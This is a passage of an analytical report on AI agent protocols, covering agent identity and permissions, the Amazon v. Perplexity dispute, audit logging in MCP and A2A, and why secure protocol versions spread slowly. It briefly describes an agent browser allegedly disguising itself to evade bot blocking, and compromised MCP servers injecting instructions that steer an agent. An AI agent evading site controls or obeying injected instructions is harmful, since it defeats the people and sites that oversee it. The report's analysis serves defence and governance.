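|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Only if the operator uses a separate key for each program | The domain that publishes the key | No information |
| A2A Agent Card | Name and version of the agent offering a service | Optional | No information |
| SPIFFE | A particular running program | The organisation that issued the certificate | No standard field |
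| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent with a key in Visa's directory | A company that Visa has vetted | Optional data for recognising the customer |
| KYA-OS | The agent's own identifier | Credentials from an issuer that the shop trusts | A signed delegation, from the second level up |
| Personal Agent Protocol | The agent's registered keys | The agent's published metadata | The customer's sign-in and chosen permissions |

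### The Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", starts from the customer's account. Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026 with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. They published a draft three days later and version 1.0 on 13 November. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), from poppy.md, an independent tracker of the protocol, says Poppy addresses whether the customer has allowed this agent to act on their account, and how far, a question it says the other protocols leave open. This overstates Poppy's novelty, since MCP's OAuth flow and AP2's payment mandates already deal with parts of the question.

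A participating company publishes a file, poppy.json, that specifies how agents should sign in and whether they should use the company's website, its programming interfaces or the company's own agent. An agent can start as a guest, for instance to check stock. If the task involves an account, the customer signs in on the company's page and chooses what the agent may do. Personal Agent Protocol also lets a company accept an agent that signs in with the customer's email and password, but the agent still gets only the permissions the company allows for that kind of sign-in.

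The same session also covers web pages. The agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the website applies the customer's permissions on each page. This extends the permissions to agents that click through a website, where MCP has no effect, but only if those agents choose to take part.

The October draft offered a choice between read and write access. In version 1.0, companies can define their own scopes, explain them in plain language, and flag those that allow irreversible changes. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, gives the example of an airline that lets any agent search for flights, shows an itinerary only to an agent whose user has signed in, and requires the user's approval for a purchase. At Turkish Airlines, one of the first adopters, an agent needs only a booking number and a surname to find a booking. Many airlines already apply this test to people,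 and it shows only that the agent knows two facts about the passenger.

Sierra announced that every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically and that Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks for it on every site it visits. But on 17 November, Park found that the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury still followed version 0.4, which agents that support only version 1.0 can't use. Synchrony, which Sierra had also described as live, was still exploring how to use the protocol. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are on the roadmap. Until then, a company can establish that a customer signed in and granted a permission, but it doesn't have the customer's signature for a particular action.

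### Who can keep an agent out

Once a site can tell agents apart, it can treat them differently. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, any agent can call a shop's checkout, but according to agenticcommerce.dev, the shop may accept or decline transactions agent by agent. AI platforms can also choose which shops to list, and a business that wants to appear in ChatGPT has to apply. A shop could use an agent's signature to exclude it for placing fraudulent orders, or for repeatedly finding customers a better price elsewhere.

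The best argument for a shared registry is that few shops can investigate every operator themselves. One organisation can do the vetting for everybody and remove a fraudulent agent everywhere at once, but an agent it wrongly rejects also loses access everywhere. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, warns that agents would then depend on "a handful of gatekeeping institutions". The consultant Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent can still reach them, and who can change the default terms.

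The technical design only partly determines how much power a registry has. Visa runs the directory for its protocol, so it decides who gets in. Web Bot Auth lets every operator host its own directory, and DIDs need no directory owner, but shops still have to decide whose keys or credentials to trust. Whoever makes that decision for them becomes a registry in practice. Cloudflare is well placed to do so because it wrote the original Web Bot Auth proposal, worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol, and already filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, using its own list of approved bots. An operator that Cloudflare declined to list would find it hard to avoid the consequences, although none of this is evidence of abuse.

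The same companies also tend to support competing protocols. Stripe and Shopify support both Visa's protocol and the Personal Agent Protocol. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) records that Visa, Cloudflare and OpenAI joined the Personal Agent Protocol as design partners on 9 October. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* notes that Sierra's co-founder serves on OpenAI's board. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the partners named by 11 October. By then, Amazon was in court over whether it could block another company's agent.

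### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, evaded Amazon's bot-blocking systems, registered views of ads that no human had seen, and exposed customers' data to attackers. Amazon argues that agents must identify themselves and stay off sites whose owners have refused them entry. Perplexity replied that Comet was the user's authorised representative and that Amazon was trying to preserve its control over customers. Cloudflare had separately reported that Perplexity used "stealth" techniques against blocking. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services and so has an interest, but Chaffer reasonably concludes that Amazon's security concerns can't be dismissed.

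Neither side disputed that customers had asked the Assistant to shop for them. The legal question was whose permission mattered under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This US federal anti-hacking law penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had revoked its own. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported on 2 April that the injunction was on hold.

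The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The decision depended on how the Comet browser works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminally liable for directing an agent. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed this reading in a joint brief.

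Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. The case continues in the district court.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest, and concerns Amazon's likelihood of success under the CFAA and a similar California law, on the evidence so far. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open other claims against Perplexity and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the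 law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. Amazon could at least close their accounts, but the court record contains no indication that it has, perhaps because those users are also its customers.

If Comet had signed its requests, Amazon would have known at once that the visitor was Comet and that Perplexity operated it. The signature would not have settled whether Amazon could refuse, but it would have made refusal easier. An operator that expects to be blocked therefore has a reason not to sign. The August ruling does little to change this, because the CFAA claim failed on the question of access, not on whether Comet had disguised itself. Voluntary signing will probably spread only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

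### Delegation and platform permission

Chaffer, writing before the courts ruled, proposed that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for and platform permission should determine where it may act. Under this proposal, the customer's instruction would make Comet her representative, but Comet would have to identify itself and Amazon could still turn it away. Chaffer rightly treats the user's authority and the site's permission as separate facts that need separate evidence, but the proposal favours Amazon on the point in dispute. Chaffer recognises that an agent with perfect credentials may be useless if platforms refuse it, and calls for open standards with fair access, but does not say on what grounds a platform may refuse.

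A second JOLT commentary, Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, criticises the Ninth Circuit for relying on where the software runs. Many newer agents run on the provider's servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer, and the court left open whether a provider that controls an agent in this way is itself gaining access. Wu proposes a presumption that the provider inherits the user's authorization as long as the agent is carrying out the user's task. The provider would lose it if it used the session for its own ends, such as a separate commercial project.

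Wu's test is hard for a platform to apply because the platform never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through a lawsuit. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, and its usefulness depends on what the agent's operator has kept in its logs. Wu's test still suits agents better than one based on the location of a server, which the user may not know and the provider can change. It is also partly compatible with Chaffer's division, because Wu would let platforms enforce their permission by contract and technical blocking, but not through a criminal statute.

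### Privacy objections and the designs offered in reply

People who browse a shop without logging in expect some anonymity, which agent identification can reduce even if no credential contains a name. If each user's agent has its own long-lasting key, sites can use that key to track the user from one site to another. Sites can't tell users apart by a key that all of an operator's users share, but sharing works well only where the operator keeps the key on its own servers. A browser like Comet would have to store the shared key on every user's computer, where others could extract it. Agents that run on users' own computers, which the Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects best, are therefore among the hardest to identify without tracking their users.

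In the Personal Agent Protocol, a session continues when a guest signs in, so a question they asked anonymously becomes part of the same visit as their account activity. The protocol's website presents this to companies as a way to understand customers' behaviour across channels. A shopper who asks a pharmacy's agent about a medicine, then signs in to change an unrelated order, might not want the two linked.

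*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the October draft that uses pairwise user IDs, which give each company a different identifier for the same person. Two companies can't match their records by comparing these identifiers, but they can if the customer gives both the same email or delivery address. The IETF's Privacy Pass, published in 2024, reveals less about the user. An issuer vouches for a user with tokens that it can't recognise later, and a site that receives one learns only that the issuer vouched for somebody. That is enough for checking stock but not for cancelling an order, because the shop has to know who the customer is. Privacy Pass also makes it harder to exclude one abusive user without penalising everyone who relies on the same issuer.

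These designs limit what shops can learn, but not what the agent's operator can. Neely warns that a party with access to sessions across many businesses will learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them to target advertising or charge people different prices. Running the agent on the user's machine would help only if the data stayed there. Comet runs locally but still sends Perplexity screenshots of the pages its Assistant works on.

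## What agent protocols record for audit

Consent records and signed requests help a shop decide whether to let an agent act. If the agent then causes harm, someone has to reconstruct what happened. Suppose a customer asks an assistant when a wheelchair will arrive, and the assistant cancels the order. An investigator would want to know:

1. Who authorised the cancellation, and within what limits?
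2. Which agent made the call, and which AI model was it running?
3. What had the model read, including the customer's request, tool descriptions and web pages?
4. What did the agent do, in what order, and what came back?
5. Has anyone altered or deleted part of the record?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording much the same things. It says developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent into use, should protect the logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep the agents' records consistent. The MCP and A2A protocols require very little of this.

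### What MCP and A2A require

An MCP request to cancel the order contains a request ID, the tool's name, its inputs (such as the order number), the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The name and version of the agent application are optional. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against relying on these self-reported details for security decisions. The core specification defines no field for the model, the user or the user's instruction. If the shop uses OAuth, it can use the access token to trace the request to the customer's account, but not to the conversation behind it.

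Model Context Protocol does not require clients or servers to keep the messages they exchange. Clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit, but the protocol does not define what a log entry contains or how long to keep it. The security duties for servers are otherwise stricter than those for clients, but they don't mention logs.

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol also made it harder to piece events together from the server's side. It removed sessions, whose IDs could link one client's calls, and a server can no longer assume that two requests on the same connection belong to the same conversation. If the connection breaks while the shop is processing a cancellation, the client must resend the request under a new ID, so two cancellation requests in the log could reflect one decision or two. When the shop's server asks the customer to confirm in the middle of a call, the answer also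 arrives under a different ID, and the server has to add its own identifier to connect the answer to the original request.

The same revision of Model Context Protocol also requires clients that connect over the web to repeat the tool's name in a message header, so that gateways can direct traffic without opening each message. A company that sends its agents' traffic through a gateway can use these headers to keep its own list of the tools they called. This list gives investigators better evidence than an agent's transcript because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the audited process writes the transcript itself, in files that its own tools can modify.

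The revision deprecated MCP's Logging feature, through which servers sent log messages to clients. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that established logging tools do this better and that the feature added complexity for little value. This is reasonable, and the loss to audit is small because servers chose what to report. But the documentation for MCP's official Python SDK states that "Nothing in-protocol replaces it", so developers now decide entirely what their servers log.

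A2A gives an investigator more information. Each task has an ID, a state such as "working" or "completed", and outputs, and another ID groups related tasks. But according to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, the messages carry no user or client identity, because the connection's login establishes that separately. A saved copy of the messages therefore doesn't show who sent them. Under the specification, agents SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations. The only mandatory rule on logs in that part of the specification is that they MUST NOT include credentials or personal data unless the data is needed and properly protected. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the AAIF's website, Ghumare (2026) adds that tasks are stored in the computer's memory by default. Unless the developer changes this, the task records disappear when the server restarts.

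*AgentRFC* (2026), a security study of five agent protocols, also found no mandatory audit trail in MCP and no audit obligations in A2A. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reported in November that MCP still does not define end-to-end audit when one agent delegates to another. The paper proposes legal infrastructure to fill such gaps, which is a reason to emphasise them, but the text of the July revision supports the finding.

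### What extensions and telemetry add

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for telemetry, the data that software produces about its own operation. One of its main techniques is tracing, in which every program that handles part of a job passes on the same trace ID. The July revision documents where this ID goes in an MCP message. The sample value has four parts: a version number, a 32-character trace ID, a 16-character ID for the step that made the call, and a flag showing whether the caller recorded the trace. PPC Land's *mcp forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that a trace can then follow one tool call from the agent application to the MCP server and on to whatever the server calls next.

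With a shared trace ID, the assistant's company and the shop could match their records of the wheelchair order. But the ID is optional in MCP, and it helps only if each company passes it on and keeps its records. Engineers also often store only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow server but may leave out the cancellation in dispute.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI cover calls to models and tools. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) found in the spring that the conventions were still experimental and recorded what happened during an agent's run, but not which business policy applied to the agent. In September, Ghumare reported that developers were still complaining that a single request can pass through A2A, a gateway and several MCP servers, each with separate instrumentation.

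A2A also has a Traceability extension, which Google's *A2A Extensions* describes as a list of steps, each a call to a tool or another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its list can be nested inside the caller's to show the whole chain of calls. The vendor Aion publishes a different traceability extension that only sends trace IDs with a request and doesn't require the receiving agent to return anything. A company that buys a product with "A2A traceability" therefore has to check which extension it uses.

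None of these additions proves that a record is unaltered. The usual technique for detecting changes is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a change to an old entry breaks every later link. *SMCP* (2026) proposes a variant of MCP in which signed, tamper-evident entries are mandatory and identify the end user and the chain of delegation. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records for A2A that others can verify offline. An operator that controls the whole log can still change it and rebuild the hash chain, unless it regularly gives the latest fingerprint to someone outside. A hash chain also can't reveal events that the software never recorded, such as messages that two agents exchanged through a shared file instead of the protocol.

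| What the investigator needs | MCP | A2A | Optional additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Access token, if the server uses authorization | Login details, separate from the messages | Signed mandates, for payments |
| Which agent and model | Optional, unverified application name; no field for the model | Agent Card for the agent that offers the service | Model details in telemetry |
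| What the model had read | Tool inputs and results, but not the user's instruction | Messages between the agents | Prompts, if the deployer records them |
| What the agent did | Clients SHOULD log tool usage | Agents SHOULD provide audit trails | Traces that link the steps |
| Proof that nobody altered the record | None | None | Research proposals |

The deployer has to fill the remaining gaps, and published advice may not be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample A2A log entry that records the time, both agents' identities, the task, the scopes and the outcome. The entry has no field for the model or the human user, and nothing to show whether it was later altered. The accompanying text also recommends logging the authorization token, which is risky because anyone who reads the log could use the token until it expires. The sample code avoids this risk by storing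 only the scopes.

### Kang and Diponegoro's comparison

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols as of June 2026 on six dimensions of governance. They drew the dimensions from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and regulatory frameworks, including the EU AI Act. On each dimension, they gave a protocol 2 points if its specification met their full definition, 1 if it met part of it, and 0 if it had nothing relevant, for a maximum of 12.

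| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserving dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (IBM) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The Agent Network Protocol routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. No protocol fully met the requirements for any dimension. The definition of audit requires a tamper-evident log that lets someone reconstruct the decision process exactly. ERC-8004 received its point because blockchain records are hard to alter, and MCP received its point for sessions and structured tool results.

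The totals are a poor measure of how well these protocols govern ordinary agents. The dimensions describe groups of agents that make joint decisions, as in the paper's example of five agents deciding whether a system design meets compliance rules. An assistant that cancels an order has no other agents to vote with, so a zero for voting isn't a defect. Kang and Diponegoro also acknowledge that the method scores specifications, not deployments. They note that Amazon's commercial platform for agents includes audit logging, so a company can keep good records while using a protocol that scores 1. IBM's protocol, one of the five protocols scored, had merged into A2A by the time of Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025).

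The audit and human escalation columns are the useful ones here, but the zeros for escalation look too harsh. The definition requires both a mechanism for sending a decision to a human and the conditions that trigger it. MCP servers can pause a call to ask the user a question. An A2A agent can put a task into an "authorization required" state when it needs a credential or a person's approval, and if its client is another agent, that agent can pass the request to its own client. Neither protocol specifies when an agent must do this, but a mechanism without conditions seems to qualify for the 1 point that the scoring rules give for partial coverage.

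MCP's point for audit rested partly on sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed. Structured results remain, and the revision added documented trace IDs, so the score could stay at 1. But Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A no credit for its Traceability extension, which they describe as adding "correlation IDs", though by Google's description it does considerably more. If they treated MCP's trace IDs the same way, its audit score could fall to 0. A more generous reading would give both protocols a point for audit and another for escalation. Across these readings, MCP's total would range from 0 to 2, so the finding that its specification provides little for audit still holds.

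### The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. Providers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output or stopping them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

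These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that cancels retail orders probably falls outside both groups.

The Act is narrower than Kang and Diponegoro's dimensions in that it does not expressly require tamper-evident logs or an exact replay of a decision, and it leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. It is also more demanding, because its duties bind the companies involved whatever the protocol requires. A recruitment agent could follow every MUST in MCP and still violate the Act by keeping no log. An application with a well-designed stop button and approval screen could help its provider meet the oversight duty, even though MCP scores 0 for human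 escalation.

The Act does less to connect records across companies. If a recruitment agent calls another company's tool to check a qualification, the tool's operator may have no duty to keep logs. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, though it exempts many free and open-source tools. The provider could use that agreement to demand matching trace IDs and access to logs, which neither MCP nor A2A provides by default.

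### Why audit has been specified less than consent and identity

A shop's server needs a valid token before it releases a customer's order, and it must recognise an agent before it can treat that agent differently. Neither step requires a log. Two companies can connect their products without keeping any record, so developers trying to get a connection working have little reason to agree on what to record. A conformance test also can't check whether the server's operator will still have the log in six months.

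Logs also cost money to store and search, especially if they include everything a model read, and they can expose private information. A complete record of the wheelchair order would contain the customer's request and perhaps details of a disability. Aion advises developers to remove or hash values such as email addresses before logging them. Hashing replaces the address with a code computed from it, so an investigator who knows the address can still find the matching entries. Hashing doesn't work for the customer's instruction, because the investigator needs to read it.

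A log is also legal evidence. If the assistant's company stores the customer's question next to the cancellation, the customer can use the record to prove the mistake. The company pays for the log, while much of the benefit goes to customers, shops and regulators. The company still has some reason to keep it, because the same log would protect it against a customer who asked for the cancellation and later denied it. Nothing in Van Gent's proposal suggests that fear of liability influenced MCP's maintainers, whose stated reasons concern overlap and complexity.

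Payment protocols specify more because the companies that move the money want evidence before they complete a purchase. AP2's signed mandates are therefore part of the transaction. The nearest equivalent for MCP would be a rule that servers reject any tool call without a trace ID. This would add only a few characters to each message and be easy to test, but companies could still delete their logs.

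## Why protocols spread and why secure versions spread slowly

A rule that servers must reject tool calls without a trace ID would be easy to follow, but no shop would want to be the first to enforce it. The shop would turn away every assistant that didn't yet send the ID, and some customers would order elsewhere. Improvements to a popular protocol often run into this problem, because the same things that make a protocol spread also make it hard to replace.

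### Network effects and lock-in

Suppose 20 assistants need to connect to 1,000 shops. Without a shared protocol, developers may have to build 20,000 separate connections. A shared protocol lets each of the 1,020 parties adapt its software just once. Each shop that adopts the protocol makes it more useful to the assistants, and vice versa. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as the number of other users grows.

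Network effects also cause lock-in. An operator that moves to a better protocol alone loses contact with everyone who hasn't moved. A central authority can solve this by moving everybody at once. ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, did this on 1 January 1983, when it permanently disabled its original protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. But ARPANET was small and had a single sponsor, and nobody has that kind of control over today's internet.

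Secure versions of protocols usually arrive after users are locked in to insecure ones. Bucknall and colleagues recount that security was a low priority on the early internet because its users were a small academic community who mostly trusted each other. In November 1988, a self-replicating program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected at the time. Engineers developed safer protocols over the following decades, but these had to compete with insecure ones already in use. Buyers also tend to treat the insecure product's price as normal, which makes them less willing to pay for security than if the cheaper option had never existed.

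### A model of the decision to switch

A simple model shows why an operator might sensibly delay switching to a secure version. Let *q* be the share of the network that still uses the old version, *b* the value of connecting to everyone, *s* the operator's own benefit from better security, and *c* the cost of switching.

If the two versions are incompatible, an operator that stays can reach only the other users of the old version, which is worth *bq*. An operator that switches can reach only those who have already switched, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*). It also gains *s* and pays *c*. Switching is better only if *b*(1 − *q*) + *s* − *c* > *bq*, which simplifies to:

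*q* < 1/2 + (*s* − *c*)/(2*b*)

If *b* = 10, *s* = 1 and *c* = 3, the right-hand side is 1/2 − 2/20 = 0.4, so nobody gains by switching until 60% of the network has switched. All numbers in this model are illustrative.

If the new version can also communicate with the old one, an operator reaches everyone whether it switches or not. The value of connection cancels out, and the condition for switching becomes *s* > *c*. With the same numbers, no operator switches, however many others have. Compatibility removes both the risk of isolation and the pressure to follow the majority. Because up-to-date parties still accept the insecure old version, an attacker may also be able to force two of them to use it with each other.

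With a penalty *L* for not switching, the conditions become *q* < 1/2 + (*s* + *L* − *c*)/(2*b*) for incompatible versions and *s* + *L* > *c* for compatible ones.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible versions | Switching pays once 60% have switched | Switching pays once 45% have switched |
| Compatible versions | Switching never pays | Switching pays immediately |

If the two versions are incompatible and the penalty for staying on the old one is 3, each operator gets 8 if all of them switch and 7 if all of them stay. But the first to switch would reach nobody and get −2. The penalty would have to exceed 12 to make that operator switch, whereas anything over 2 is enough if the versions are compatible. This is a good argument for introducing a secure version alongside the old one, penalising operators who don't switch, and removing the old version only when most have.

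The model leaves out benefits to other people. If each switch also gave other people protection worth 4, the total benefit of 5 would exceed the cost of 3, but an operator that counts only its own benefit of 1 would still not switch. The model also assumes that all operators are identical and that each runs only one version, and both assumptions matter when comparing it with real protocols.

### HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

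| Protocol | What it adds | Adoption | Compatible with the old system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption of web traffic | Half of the most popular sites by default in 2017; widespread now | Yes, browsers open both kinds of site |
| IPv6 | Many more internet addresses | 42% or 50% of users in April 2026, depending on the measure | No, so operators run both or translate |
| DNSSEC | Proof that the address given for a domain name is genuine | 36% validation and 7% secure delegation in 2025 | Yes, unsigned domains still work |
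| RPKI | Proof of which network may announce a block of addresses | 67% of routes in June 2026 | Yes, unsigned routes still work |

HTTPS fits the compatible case well. A site lost no visitors by staying unencrypted, and it gained little from encryption because eavesdropping mostly harmed the visitors. To encrypt, it had to buy a certificate and complete an installation that even knowledgeable people found too complex. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual move to HTTPS to three developments. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, made certificates free and easy to install, which lowered *c*. Browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, which created a penalty for sites that wanted to keep their visitors. The US government's mandate created a legal penalty for federal sites.

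These changes came within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed. The mandate probably had the smallest direct effect, since federal sites are a tiny part of the web. The browser makers had no legal authority over websites, but they could penalise sites everywhere by changing their own products.

IPv6 is the best test of the incompatible case, though it isn't mainly a security upgrade. It became a standard in 1998. According to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, a regional internet registry, half of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 in April. APNIC's own measurement, which weights each economy by its estimated number of internet users, was 42%.

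In the model, adoption of an incompatible protocol stays near zero until something pushes it past the tipping point. IPv6 instead grew gradually, because operators could run both versions and companies such as Cloudflare connect users of one to services on the other. Each operator therefore faced something closer to the compatible test, *s* > *c*, and they passed it at different times. Many established providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and could share scarce addresses among customers, so they had little reason to hurry. Newer providers, such as Reliance Jio in India, had no old investment to protect and often found IPv6 cheaper. APNIC therefore does not consider the slow pace a failure. It was reasonable for each provider, but the internet as a whole now has to maintain two systems and the equipment that links them.

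DNSSEC, which dates from 2005, protects the directory that translates domain names into internet addresses. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives separate adoption rates for validation (checking signatures) and secure delegation, which reflect decisions by different parties. As CircleID explains, validation depends largely on which directory service an internet provider uses, while secure delegation shows whether a domain's operator has set up signatures. A signature protects only users whose directory service checks it, so a domain operator gains little from signing as long as most services don't check.

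Adoption has also been difficult. Operators had to complete manual steps with several companies, and a mistake could make a domain unreachable. The tools are now much better, yet adoption is still rising slowly. This could mean that making adoption easier is not enough on its own, but many domains still can't use the most useful tool. Several national registries, including those for .ch and .se, update the necessary records automatically, much like Let's Encrypt. Registries for generic domains need approval to do this from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. This affects .com, which has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total. The IETF has since published guidelines intended to help win that approval. The technology already works, so for most of those domains the next reduction in *c* depends on a governance decision.

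Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. By mistake or on purpose, a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and draw in their traffic. RPKI lets the holder of the addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them, and lets other networks filter out conflicting announcements. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* reports that signed statements covered 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 routes on 29 June 2026. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* cites a different monitor that put coverage somewhat above 60% in April.

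Filtering has spread more slowly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that signing is low-risk and has good tools, whereas a network that filters may drop legitimate traffic. Indonesia's filtering rate was only a little over 22%. This matches the model, since the network that filters bears the risk while much of the benefit goes to the owners of hijacked addresses. Signatures that few networks check don't protect much, so the 67% overstates how secure routing is.

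China is an exception to the gradual pattern. According to the network-monitoring company Kentik, it went from the largest part of the internet without RPKI to signing the vast majority of its routes within weeks. Thousands of operators deciding separately whether RPKI is worth adopting would rarely move that fast. More likely, a few large operators moved together, which the model rules out by assuming that operators act independently.

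### How the model applies to MCP

Bucknall and colleagues point out that MCP reached an estimated 70,000 potential servers in about 15 months, while the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. They also cite more than 170,000 tools. The comparison with the internet makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it is, because an early internet host was an expensive institutional computer, while a developer can run an MCP server on a laptop. "Potential" servers also aren't necessarily in use. Zhou and colleagues' scan found far fewer live servers, though it could not detect those on users' own machines.

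The security rules have changed while the network was growing. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, points out that the first version had no authorization framework. OAuth arrived in March 2025, and the rule against using one service's token at another followed that June. Servers from the first year probably still rely on assumptions that the specification has dropped. Old servers can often keep working (MCP still supports its earlier registration method, for example), so their operators must decide whether the added security is worth more to them than the update costs.

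Adopting a secure version is easier than it was for HTTPS because most developers can just update their SDK. But the update is only part of the work. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP's July 2026 revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to the developers and companies that use it.

A server's operator may also gain little from updating. Dhamsania describes how a compromised server whose output an agent trusts can insert instructions that affect the agent's later calls to other servers. A shop with a poorly secured server could therefore cause losses at its customers' banks or email providers, and it has little reason to count those losses when it decides whether to update.

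Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions exist for MCP to develop a security deficit like the internet's, though they don't claim to have shown that it already has one. They propose remedies drawn from the history of HTTPS: free automated scanning of servers, SDKs that warn users about unverified servers, and requirements from large customers. Stronger penalties are possible. Card networks, for example, moved fraud losses onto parties that had not adopted chip cards. But a penalty works only if people have a secure version to switch to, and for many threats to agents there isn't one yet. MCP's official registry, for instance, left source-code scanning for later.

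### The dispute over launching local servers

In April 2026, MCP's maintainers had to choose between making a fix that would break compatibility and leaving an insecure path open. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer. The agent application starts such a server by running a command from a configuration file, then exchanges messages with it through "stdio", a standard channel between programs on one machine. The official SDKs didn't check the command before it ran.

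OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP's design. The company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and their reports led to at least ten public vulnerability records. They also placed a harmless test server in nine of 11 MCP registries. OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem once, in the SDKs, so that every product built on them would inherit the protection. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists its four proposals:

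- **Manifests.** Applications would launch only servers described in a verified file, not arbitrary commands. This would be the most thorough change, but every existing local server would stop launching until its author published such a file.
- **An allowlist.** The SDK would block high-risk programs by default. This would be easier to introduce, but OX itself found a product whose allowlist attackers could bypass by adding arguments to a permitted program.
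- **An opt-in flag.** Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command could include changeable arguments. Servers with fixed commands could carry on as before.
- **Marketplace checks.** Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities.

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX Security, it called the behaviour "expected", regarded the design as a secure default, and held application developers responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has chosen to run the server. The SDK doesn't restrict what a server can do, so whoever deploys one with reduced privileges has to enforce the restriction. The security vendor ARMO adds that other developer tools have long run commands from configuration files,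 which shows that Anthropic's choice was conventional but not that it was safe. One common format for setting up coding environments runs such commands without asking the user for trust, whereas MCP at least requires approval for each server.

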